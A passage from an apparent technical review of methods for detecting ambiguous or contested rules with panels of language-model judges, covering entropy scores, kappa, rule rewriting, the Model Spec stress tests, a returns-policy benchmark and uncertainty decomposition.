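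Averages also hide new disagreements. For each rule and strategy, the researchers compared the average fall in entropy on cases that had divided the models with the average rise on cases where they had agreed. On Rule 47, the rise was larger for every strategy except Surplus Meaning. Overall entropy still fell because the models had divided on about six times as many cases as they had agreed on. Part of the rise was inevitable, since entropy that starts at 0 can only go up, but the rise still means that a case can look settled under one prompt and contested under another.

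### Fewer strategies can mean more disagreement

He and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement when interpreters have fewer strategies to choose from. They write that entropy will be less than or equal to its initial value, "since the sampling space is smaller". As a general claim this is false. Take the scooter again, with ten strategies for a ban and two against:

H(10/12, 2/12) = 0.65 bits

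With only Narrow, General Terms, Broad and Omitted Case left, two interpreters ban the scooter and two admit it, so the entropy rises to 1 bit. Removing interpreters who agree with the majority makes the rest more evenly divided.

The same happened in their own data. In a side experiment, they searched for the small groups of strategies that disagreed most, using Qwen2.5-32B as the only judge. On Rule 43, one such group averaged 0.54 bits of entropy, compared with 0.28 for all twelve strategies together. After the first three or four strategies, adding more barely raised the score and often lowered it.

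The claim does hold on average if the strategies are dropped at random. Let P be the distribution of verdicts over all the strategies and Pₖ the distribution over k of them chosen at random. Each strategy is equally likely to stay, so the expected share of each verdict remains what it was: E[Pₖ] = P. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the average of the entropies of several distributions can't exceed the entropy of their average. Therefore

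E[H(Pₖ)] ≤ H(E[Pₖ]) = H(P)

For the scooter, there are 495 ways to keep four of the twelve strategies:

| Strategies kept that admit the scooter | Number of ways | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 240 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 45 | 1 bit |

The average is 0.48 bits, below the original 0.65. This is the same bias that makes scores from ten samples too low.

Naming a strategy changes what all five models in the experiment do but removes none of them, so neither the claim nor the proof applies. Only a test can show whether the models then agree more. The proof does show that scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable. Shortening the list at random usually lowers disagreement, even though the rule hasn't changed.

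### Rewriting the rules

If D measures something about a rule, clearer wording should lower it. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite rules, rewarding it more when the twelve strategies agreed on the new version and when that version stayed close to the old text. They chose the five rules with the highest entropy across strategies and trained on cases that had split the verdicts of the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, almost evenly. They then tested the rewrites on the 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of training.

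Seven people compared each new version with the original. They gave it 1 if the meaning was mostly preserved, −1 if it had changed significantly, and 0 if they were really unsure. These are the versions that the researchers selected:

| Rule | Old wording | New wording | Entropy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 → 0.027 | 0.43 |
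| 4 | "respect" privacy, family, property and so on | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 | 0.71 |
| 5 | "respect" freedom of thought, religion and so on | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.317 → 0.051 | 0.67 |
| 42 | "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 → 0.033 | 1.00 |
| 53 | "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 → 0.016 | 1.00 |

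These effects are very large. If even one of the twelve strategies differs from the rest, the entropy is at least 0.41 bits, so an average of 0.033 means that all twelve matched in at least 92% of the conversations.

For Rules 2, 4 and 5, a good explanation is that the old wording really did cause contestation. All three went from "must" to "must not". If a park sign says "Visitors must promote quiet", it isn't obvious whether a woman reading on a bench complies, but she clearly does if it says "Visitors must not make noise". Similarly, a pancake recipe may or may not "discourage and oppose" torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it. The rewrite settles whether silence complies by changing what the rule requires, and Rule 2 accordingly got the lowest rating of the five. The rewrite doesn't settle the harder question of what counts as degrading treatment.

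That explanation doesn't work for Rules 42 and 53, which still impose a positive duty. "Prioritize actions that reduce" risks seems no clearer than "minimize" them, and two people who disagreed about whether a recipe minimises long-term risks could have the same argument about the new version. The annotators found no change of meaning in either rule. If they were right, and the old rule was contested, the new one should be contested too. The near-total agreement may then come from the judge reacting to the wording rather than the meaning.

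Knowing which way the verdicts went would help to decide, but entropy doesn't show it. The judge may now find that every recipe fails to "prioritize actions" of the right kind. Those verdicts would be consistent, but most ordinary conversations would fail by the same reading. Annotators who compare the two sentences without applying them to any cases would not notice this.

A low entropy score can be misleading. In a cruder method of rewriting the rules, the small model proposed ten revisions at a time, and a program kept the one with the lowest entropy. Rule 53 ended up requiring every response to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safe behaviour. It is easy to judge whether a response contains a song, but the annotators gave this version −0.86. Low entropy shows that the judge can apply a rule consistently, but the rewriting may have changed what the rule requires.

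The final test used new conversations, but the rewritten rules were still graded by Qwen2.5-32B under the same twelve strategies used to train the rewriting model. The rewriting model could therefore have learned phrases that Qwen2.5-32B happens to interpret uniformly. One way to test this is to give other models, or people, the old and new rules with the same conversations.

### Aleatoric or epistemic?

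The paper by He and colleagues links the score D to aleatoric uncertainty, while Nadeem and colleagues, summarizing the same work, call it a method for modelling "epistemic uncertainty over statutory ambiguity". To be aleatoric, D would have to depend on the rule and the case, not on who judges them.

The results for Rule 3 are hard to reconcile with the description in *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a short abstract of the project, of the five models and the twelve strategies as two ways to simulate the same panel of reasonable interpreters. The five models disagreed about Rule 3 more than any other rule, yet it was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under the twelve strategies, with an entropy of at most 0.03 bits. Rules 2 and 5, by contrast, were among the least disputed between models, with some dissent in only 24% and 21% of scenarios, but ranked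 third and fourth for disagreement between strategies.

The two panels can't be measuring the same property of the rule. Perhaps Qwen2.5-32B so strongly favored one answer on whether silence complies with Rule 3 that no strategy could change it. A researcher who had only the twelve strategies would then have rated the most disputed rule in the set as the clearest.

The score also depends on which strategies are used. He and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the twelve ad hoc and that other legal, ethical or cultural traditions might produce other readings. Their side experiment suggests that three or four strategies account for most of the disagreement. The rest mostly duplicate each other's verdicts, but each still counts as a full vote. When only Broad departs from the default, it has one vote in twelve, so a dispute between two major schools of legal thought scores 0.41 bits.

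It is also uncertain whether the models follow the strategy they are given. Naming a strategy changed many verdicts, especially under Narrow and Broad, and more in Gemma 2 than in some of the other models. But a changed verdict shows only that the instruction had an effect, not that the model decided as a textualist would. On Rule 43, verdicts differed most between Omitted Case and Negative Implication, although both tend to restrict a rule and one would expect their verdicts to agree. Negative Implication is also about lists, and Rule 43 doesn't contain one. Qwen2.5-32B was evidently responding to something other than the canon as a lawyer would understand it.

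Comparing D with human disagreement over the same conversations could settle some of this, but nobody made that comparison, and the seven annotators rated only the wording of the rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, a moderate correlation between a related score and human disagreement.

The experiments also took one rule at a time, whereas a real constitution contains dozens. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave. Six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 scenarios under each rule alone and under all the rules together. Depending on the model, violation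 rates differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole set. Lawyers also read each provision in light of the others, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake. But a score for a rule on its own may not hold once the rule is part of a constitution.

Liao and colleagues also provide the best sign so far that D tracks something beyond its own value. They had Gemma 4 31B rewrite the whole set of rules ten times to lower the entropy across the same twelve strategies, and kept the two best results. The procedure did not reward agreement between the verdict on the whole set and the verdicts on single rules. On 500 new scenarios, the two revised sets removed conflicts between these verdicts in 18% and 21% of cases and introduced them in 4%. The same model was again the judge, and both revised sets added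 exemptions and an order of precedence, so they changed the content of the rules as well as their clarity.

In a separate experiment, they left the rules unchanged and trained Gemma to make its verdicts on the whole set match its verdicts on single rules. The share of scenarios with a conflict fell from 71% to 38%. Since changing either the rules or the judge helped, they conclude that both contributed to the inconsistency and that it is difficult to attribute it to just one.

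## Comparing the verdicts of different models

If a model answers in all ten runs that the rule bans the scooter, repeated sampling gives a score of 0, even if every other model would answer that the scooter is allowed. Researchers can check for this by giving the same rule and case to several separately trained models, as He and colleagues did with five open models.

### What another model adds

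When one model makes the same error every time, a model trained on different data may not share it, and the two will then disagree. *Uncovering Confident Failures* scores this disagreement by measuring how much less similar answers are between models than within one model. Adding this gap to the usual single-model measure improved the prediction of wrong answers and exposed confident errors especially well on tasks with close to a single correct answer.

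That paper calls disagreement between models epistemic uncertainty. The label fits questions with one correct answer, where at least one of two disagreeing models must be wrong. But if both verdicts on the scooter are defensible, the models can disagree without either being wrong.

The entropy identity for readings also holds when models replace readings. Suppose three models always return the verdict that the scooter is banned, and two always return the verdict that it is allowed. The total entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it from differences between models. If each of the five models instead returns "banned" in 60% of runs, the total is the same, but all of it comes from variation between runs of the same model. One run per model is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

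A panel also helps only as far as its members make different mistakes, and most language models learn from overlapping collections of text and get similar training afterwards. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two models.

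As with correlated paraphrases, the correlation limits what an average can achieve. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would give an equally reliable average is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine models and ρ = 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

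Stronger models share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Adding small models has a drawback for detecting contested cases, because their independent mistakes also create disagreement on settled ones.

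Despite the shared errors, models in a panel tend to disagree more on cases that also divide humans. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models label texts using the written instructions that researchers give to human coders, and found that the models disagreed much more on the texts that had divided the humans. Kohli found a weaker relationship, a correlation of 0.30 between the entropy of the panel's verdicts and that of the human labels.

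Asking one model how ambiguous a rule is takes less computation than collecting verdicts from several models, but the model's rating can be badly wrong. Dong and colleagues had a model rate 20 policies, ten designed to make raters agree and ten to make them disagree. Its ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order, even when it was prompted to reason about disagreement. The set was designed to make such ratings fail, so this is a worst case, but it is a reason to collect actual verdicts.

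### Agreement beyond chance

Two models can agree often without agreeing about much. Suppose each bans 90 of 100 objects from the park. If they chose which ones at random, they would still both ban 81 and both admit 1, and so agree on 82. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If these two models agree on 84 objects, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.11, barely better than chance. If each had banned only 50 objects, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreeing on 84 would give a kappa of 0.68. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more judges.

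Kappa describes a whole set of cases, so it depends on which cases are in the set. A panel that agrees on every truck and sleeping bag will still have a low kappa if the researcher tests it only on scooters. A low kappa also doesn't show which cases are contested, so finding them requires a separate divergence score for each case.

### Twelve models and OpenAI's specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to use a panel in this way. The researchers wanted to find gaps and contradictions in the documents that tell models how to behave. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write a user request for each pair that set the two values against each other. The models then rewrote each request to lean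 heavily towards one value or the other. In one example, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour) and placed every response on it. The divergence score for the request is the larger of the two standard deviations across the twelve models. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A request scores 1.5 if, for example, half of the models are at 2 and half at 5 on the value with the larger spread.

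To connect this score to the quality of a rule, they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and decided whether each answer was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer counted as flagged if a majority chose either of the last two. Each row below comes from 1,000 requests:

| Requests | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
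|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. They regard these requests as the best sign of a fault in the document, because if the rules are clear and the models give very different answers, at least one answer should be acceptable.

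The table supports a weaker conclusion, that disagreement predicts well whether at least one answer will break the rules. It does little to predict whether the rest will too. Among requests where at least one model was flagged, all five were flagged 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time in the bottom row. Five different answers are bound to include a violation more often than five similar ones, even if the prohibition is perfectly clear.

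The models were also answering users, not interpreting a rule, and a rule can permit several answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed every response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the document isn't detailed enough to tell better answers from worse ones. That may be true, but nobody disputes what the document requires.

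### Three judges with the same rules

The verdicts of the three judges bear more directly on contestation, because all three applied the same text to the same response. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Counting each verdict simply as flagged or not, the rates imply roughly these values for each pair:

| Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
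|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 50.5% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 53.9% | 0.50 |

Claude and o3 differed on 32.5% of responses, more than a difference in strictness alone would explain. If Claude had flagged everything that o3 flagged and some more, they would have differed on only 12.6%, the gap between their rates. Together, the two figures imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of responses and o3 alone flagged about 10%. This fits the observation by Zhang and colleagues that no judge was consistently strict or lenient.

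They say they verified that most of the disputes came from different interpretations of the document, "rather than oversight or error". They support this with three examples and don't say how many disputes they examined.

In the clearest example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated this acceptable because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude rated it a breach of the factual accuracy requirement because it deliberately left out well-established theories. The rule leaves unclear whether an omission can make a true account inaccurate, and both verdicts have defensible reasons.

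The other two are less clear. A user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, and the model gave a simplified educational version. o3 flagged the answer under a section on regulated advice because it had no disclaimer. In the quoted reasoning, Claude discusses whether the information was proprietary but doesn't mention that section. Claude may have judged that an educational example isn't financial advice, or it may have made an error by overlooking the section.

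In the last example, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini defended the refusal with a passage that lets the assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude objected to it, citing an exception for transforming the user's own material. Each relied on an ordinary reading of its passage, but they disagreed about which passage governs. A drafter could fix that by ranking the two passages, without redefining any word.

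Running each judge several times would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance. If o3's verdict on the curriculum changed on every other run, its disagreement with Claude would mean much less.

### An ambiguous returns policy

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, did run models repeatedly. They took Amazon's returns policy, which accepts most items within 30 days if they are in "original or unused condition", and built 40 tasks around its unclear clauses. In one, a customer has tested headphones for two hours and used a wall adapter once, and wants to return both. GPT-4o mini played the customer in ten personas, giving 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B each played the service agent, who could end the conversation with an outcome such as a full refund, a partial refund, a denial or a referral to a human.

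All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. Borkakoty and colleagues compare this with each model's self-consistency, which they measured by running 98 of the scenarios three times. Two runs of the same model matched 44.7% of the time on average. They infer that each model interprets the policy in its own way.

The two figures aren't comparable, because it is much harder for four verdicts to match than for two. Suppose a single model chooses among three outcomes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Two of its runs will match 46% of the time, but four will all match only 14% of the time. The fair comparison is between pairs, and their appendix provides most of it:

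| Pair of runs | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 twice | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B twice | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 twice | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B twice | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% |
| Models from different labs, average | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 21.1% |

The models differ from each other, but by much less than the gap between 44.7% and 4.2% suggests. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with itself only slightly more often than models from different labs agreed with each other.

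Chance explains much of the agreement. Over the whole experiment, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a denial, 16% in a referral and the rest in other ways. Two outcomes drawn at random from that mix would match about 20% of the time, which is about how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed. Chance also explains part of GPT-4.1's consistency across repeated runs. Its kappa was 0.47, which implies that its preference for certain outcomes would have produced about 42% agreement on its own.

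There is independent evidence that the tasks are ambiguous. Three people studied ten of them and ticked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. They ticked several outcomes for every task, and in nine of the ten they disagreed about at least one outcome. But this does not show that the policy's ambiguity made the models diverge, because the experiment had several other sources of variation.

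The simulated customer was one source of variation in outcomes. GPT-4o mini generated the customer's lines at a temperature of 0.8, so two runs of the same scenario produced different conversations, and an agent could reach different outcomes because the customer's messages differed. In 8% of conversations the customer gave up, which the experiment also counts as an outcome.

Outcome labels can also make runs appear to disagree when they reached the same decision. In a sample record that Borkakoty and colleagues print, a customer tries to return three items, the agent accepts one, and the label is "full refund". Another run could make the same decision and label it "partial refund". When the researchers repeated the experiment with airline tasks, GPT-5's labels varied across three runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 after they merged labels that meant nearly the same thing.

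They also selected the tasks partly for instability. From a shortlist of 60, they had a model decide each task three times, and kept all 35 tasks on which its answers varied but only five of the others. This raised the share of unstable tasks from 58% to 88% before the main experiment. This is a reasonable way to build a hard benchmark, but it means the results can't show how often models disagree about ambiguous policies.

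A control with clear policies would best test whether ambiguity caused the disagreement. Borkakoty and colleagues ran one on 80 scenarios, giving the agent an extra text that resolved each ambiguity. The agent's score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale, but they report only quality scores for this test, not how often the models agreed. If ambiguity caused the disagreement, agreement should have risen sharply with the clarified policy. If agreement stayed near 45% within models, the conversations and labels would be the more likely cause.

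They argue instead from the low agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, two models from the same lab, that policy ambiguity drives the disagreement rather than differences between labs. But this evidence rules out only differences between labs. Models from the same lab can still differ in size, training and tendencies, and they would then disagree about clear policies too.

### The same rule in two languages

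Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, kept the rule fixed and varied how it was expressed. They wrote 12 requirements for a counsellor in a support conversation, such as summarising the discussion in the final turn. They expressed each requirement in both Korean and English as an affirmative sentence, a negated sentence with the same meaning ("does not finish … without summarizing"), a sentence with a condition, and a sentence with an equivalent exception. Six inexpensive models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged 60 real conversations and 144 short constructed ones.

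The models mostly gave the same verdict when a request was repeated. Over three repetitions, kappa ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five of the six models scored at least 0.85. Between models from different companies, kappa averaged 0.745 with English rules and 0.687 with Korean ones, so random sampling doesn't explain most of their disagreement. On the constructed conversations, when the models gave a verdict without a rationale, these averages were 0.71 and 0.55.

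Han and Kim had expected models from the same company to agree more, but they found no detectable difference. The disagreement was between individual models, and its size depended heavily on the form of the sentence. These are the kappas between companies on the constructed conversations, with a rationale:

| Form of the rule | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
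| With a condition | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

A difference between languages doesn't by itself prove that the models are unstable, because open texture is a property of words. If a language's nearest word for "vehicle" suggests something with an engine, the park rule would leave different cases unsettled in that language. Careful readers could then disagree more about one translation of the rule than about another.

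That can't explain the fall from 0.83 to 0.51 within Korean, where the affirmative and the negated sentence require the same thing. The conversations were also the same, so something other than the content of the rule caused the extra disagreement. In one case, a counsellor summarised the conversation as required, but under the negated Korean rule Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "violated" because the counsellor had summarised. The model had read the conversation correctly but reversed the rule's meaning. If only some models in a panel make this error, the panel will look divided over a clear rule.

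The effect may be smaller in better models. All six models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated Korean sentences in 3.5% of constructed cases, compared with up to 24.3% of equivalent pairs for the weakest of the six. Claude also wrote all the rules, and no person reviewed them, so some of the Korean negations may be awkward.

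The models disagreed in a more interesting way in 36 conversations from the same experiment, where the client only hinted at an exception. For example, a rule might excuse the counsellor from summarising if the client has said that no summary is necessary, and the client might say only, "I'll remember all of this." The exception doesn't apply if read literally, but the writer of the rule meant it to. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading about 90% of the time, and the two Gemini models did so about half the time. People who interpret rules by their text would disagree in a similar way with people who interpret them by their purpose.

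A panel's divergence score does not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. Restating the rule in an equivalent form can help separate them. If the models disagree about the negated rule but agree on the affirmative one, the rule's content is probably clear. If they still disagree about the hint under every wording and in both languages, the disagreement more likely comes from how they read the exception.

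### Amazon's ambiguity flag

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses disagreement between models to flag ambiguous text. Released in August 2025, it tests whether a chatbot's answers comply with a company's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses, but that figure doesn't measure how well the product flags ambiguity.

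According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the system first turns the company's policy document into formal rules with defined variables, such as a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service qualify for parental leave. When a customer asks a question and the chatbot replies, several language models independently translate the exchange into values for those variables. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations have the same meaning. If a translation's score falls below a threshold the company sets, the system returns "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS", with up to two competing translations and scenarios that show how they differ. Otherwise, a logic program checks the translation against the rules.

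This method is a form of self-consistency that compares answers from several models instead of repeated samples from one, and it counts two answers as matching if they are logically equivalent. But the models translate the conversation, not the policy. The formal rules the system created from the policy already encode one reading of it, so the flag can't reveal that the original document had another.

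It can still catch some open texture when the models decide whether a variable applies to a case. Suppose the park authority's rules contain a variable for whether an object is a vehicle, and a visitor asks about an electric scooter. If some models set the variable to true and others to false, the system will flag the question. If they all set it to true, the confidence is 1.0, and a reply saying the scooter is banned passes as "VALID". AWS describes such a reply as mathematically proven correct, given the premises and the rules. The proof is sound, but it relies on the models' earlier, doubtful classification of the scooter as a vehicle.

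Many flags will have more ordinary causes. AWS warns that vague descriptions of variables produce ambiguous results, and advises writing fuller ones. For example, if the description of a variable for length of service doesn't specify months, the models may translate "2 years" differently, even though its meaning isn't in dispute. A fuller description would also stop the flag for the scooter, but only because someone had decided whether scooters are vehicles.

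The system reports its findings and leaves the response to the company's own software. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends asking the user for clarification when the translations disagree. Asking helps if the user left out a fact, such as whether they work full-time, but the visitor with the scooter has left nothing out.

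## What the spread can and cannot show about its cause

Sampling, rewording, listing readings and comparing models all produce a spread of verdicts, and each leaves some doubt about whether the rule or the model caused it. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no formula can separate the two causes if it uses only the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Separating them requires further information, such as the model's verdicts on other wordings, its verdicts on clear cases, or the verdicts of people.

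### A model's answers and the true answers

Tomov and colleagues assume that every question has a true answer distribution, p*, which gives each answer a probability. If someone asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, only insulin is correct, so it has a probability of 1. If someone asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, several drugs are correct, and p* divides the probability among them. The model has its own distribution, p. Sampling the model repeatedly and using a program to group answers with the same meaning gives an estimate of p.

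They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy of the two distributions, which is the average of −log₂ p(y) when the answers y come from p*. Writing p(y) as p*(y) divided by the ratio p*(y)/p(y) splits this average in two:

−Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y) / p(y)]

The aleatoric uncertainty is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution of answers. The epistemic uncertainty is KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is 0 if the two match and grows when the model gives little probability to answers that are often right.

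When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is 0, and the model's error is −log₂ of the probability it gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large error. If the model splits 70–30 between two answers, the right one has a probability of at most 0.7, so the error is at least 0.51 bits.

Low entropy does not guarantee a small error. A model that splits 90–10 between two answers may put the 90% on the wrong one, an error of 3.32 bits. But a model whose error averages 0.2 bits over many questions can have an error that large on at most 0.2/3.32, or 6%, of them. So when a good model's entropy is low, its error is usually small. Tomov and colleagues prove both results in general, which explains why semantic entropy detected wrong answers so well on trivia questions.

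### Why the output alone is not enough

The argument fails once several answers may be correct. For any distribution p that a model might produce, the true distribution might be identical to p, in which case the model's error is 0. Or the only correct answer might be the one with the lowest probability under p, p_min, in which case the error is −log₂ p_min. With K possible answers, p_min is at most 1/K, so this error is at least log₂ K.

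The proof covers every score computed from p, including entropy and the majority's share. Each has the same value in both situations because p is the same. For example, an 80–20 split over two answers is equally consistent with an error of 0 and an error of 2.32 bits. Drawing more samples only improves the estimate of p.

Using several models doesn't avoid the problem. If two models are each certain of a different answer, the mutual information between model and answer is 1 bit. But if both answers are correct and equally probable, the average of the two models matches p* exactly.

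For a rule, p* can stand for the share of competent readers who would reach each verdict, assuming they all know the rule and the facts. Tomov and colleagues want to find the model's error, and ambiguity makes that harder. A detector of contestation instead has to measure the ambiguity itself, H(p*), and the model's error interferes with that measurement.

Suppose a model splits 50–50 on whether the park rule bans an object. Both verdicts have a probability of 0.5, and −log₂ 0.5 is 1, so the total is 1 bit whatever the readers think:

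| Readers who would ban it | Entropy of the readers' verdicts | Model's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 0% or 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The top row fits the scooter and the bottom row the sleeping bag, and as before the 50–50 output doesn't distinguish them.

A nearly unanimous output is just as hard to interpret. If 99% of a model's answers ban the scooter, their entropy is 0.08 bits. The model's error is 0.01 bits if every reader would ban the scooter and 2.33 bits if readers are evenly divided.

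Entropy would be an exact measure of contestation if the model's verdicts had the same distribution as those of competent readers. A looser match would also be useful. If a model bans an object 80% of the time and only 20% of readers would, its entropy still equals the readers', even though its majority verdict is wrong. To rank cases by how contested they are, the model's entropy only needs to rise with the readers'. The model's output alone can't show whether any of these conditions holds, so someone has to compare it with readers' verdicts.

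According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy depends on the training data matching the real world and the model's output matching the training data. For rules, the texts a model learned from would have to support each verdict in the same proportion as competent readers do, and later training would have to preserve those proportions, which it often fails to do. Tomov and colleagues found that entropy fell to 0 on most questions in instruction-tuned models, even where several answers were correct.

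### Counting answers in Wikipedia

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They started from AmbigQA and a similar set, MAQA, and estimated the probabilities from text. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A program searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both the question's subject and a possible answer, and Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact. For this question, heat had 31 passages, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The new sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

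They then drew 30 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, small models from 2024 and 2025, each with and without tuning to follow instructions. For each model they calculated the concordance, the chance that a score ranks a question with a larger error above one with a smaller error. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5, as it does for AUROC.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mutual information across the three models |
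|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MAQA* | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

The scores got worse as the true answers became more evenly spread, and on the most ambiguous questions they tended to rank the errors backwards. The theory predicts this too, because when many answers are correct, a model that spreads its answers is closer to the truth than a confident one. Tomov and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how ambiguous a question is, so nobody knows which way to read the score.

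From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. On MAQA*, small models often hadn't learned any of the correct answers, so their spread came mostly from missing knowledge. Larger models had learned more, and their spread was a weaker sign of error. This is mildly encouraging for a detector of contestation, because spread that doesn't come from missing knowledge may come from the question. But larger models' answers also varied less, and the experiment measured how well entropy detects errors, not ambiguity.

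Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well semantic entropy distinguishes ambiguous from unambiguous questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA. On yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", it was 0.50, which is chance level. These questions most resemble contested verdicts, but there were only 100 of them, so the test could have missed a weak ability to detect the conflict.

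Staliūnaitė and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, and it did better, reaching 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.60 on the conflicting-evidence questions. This is consistent with the proof, because activations can carry information that the answer probabilities do not. But the classifier needed training questions labeled for ambiguity, so someone would have to label which cases are contested before training one for rules.

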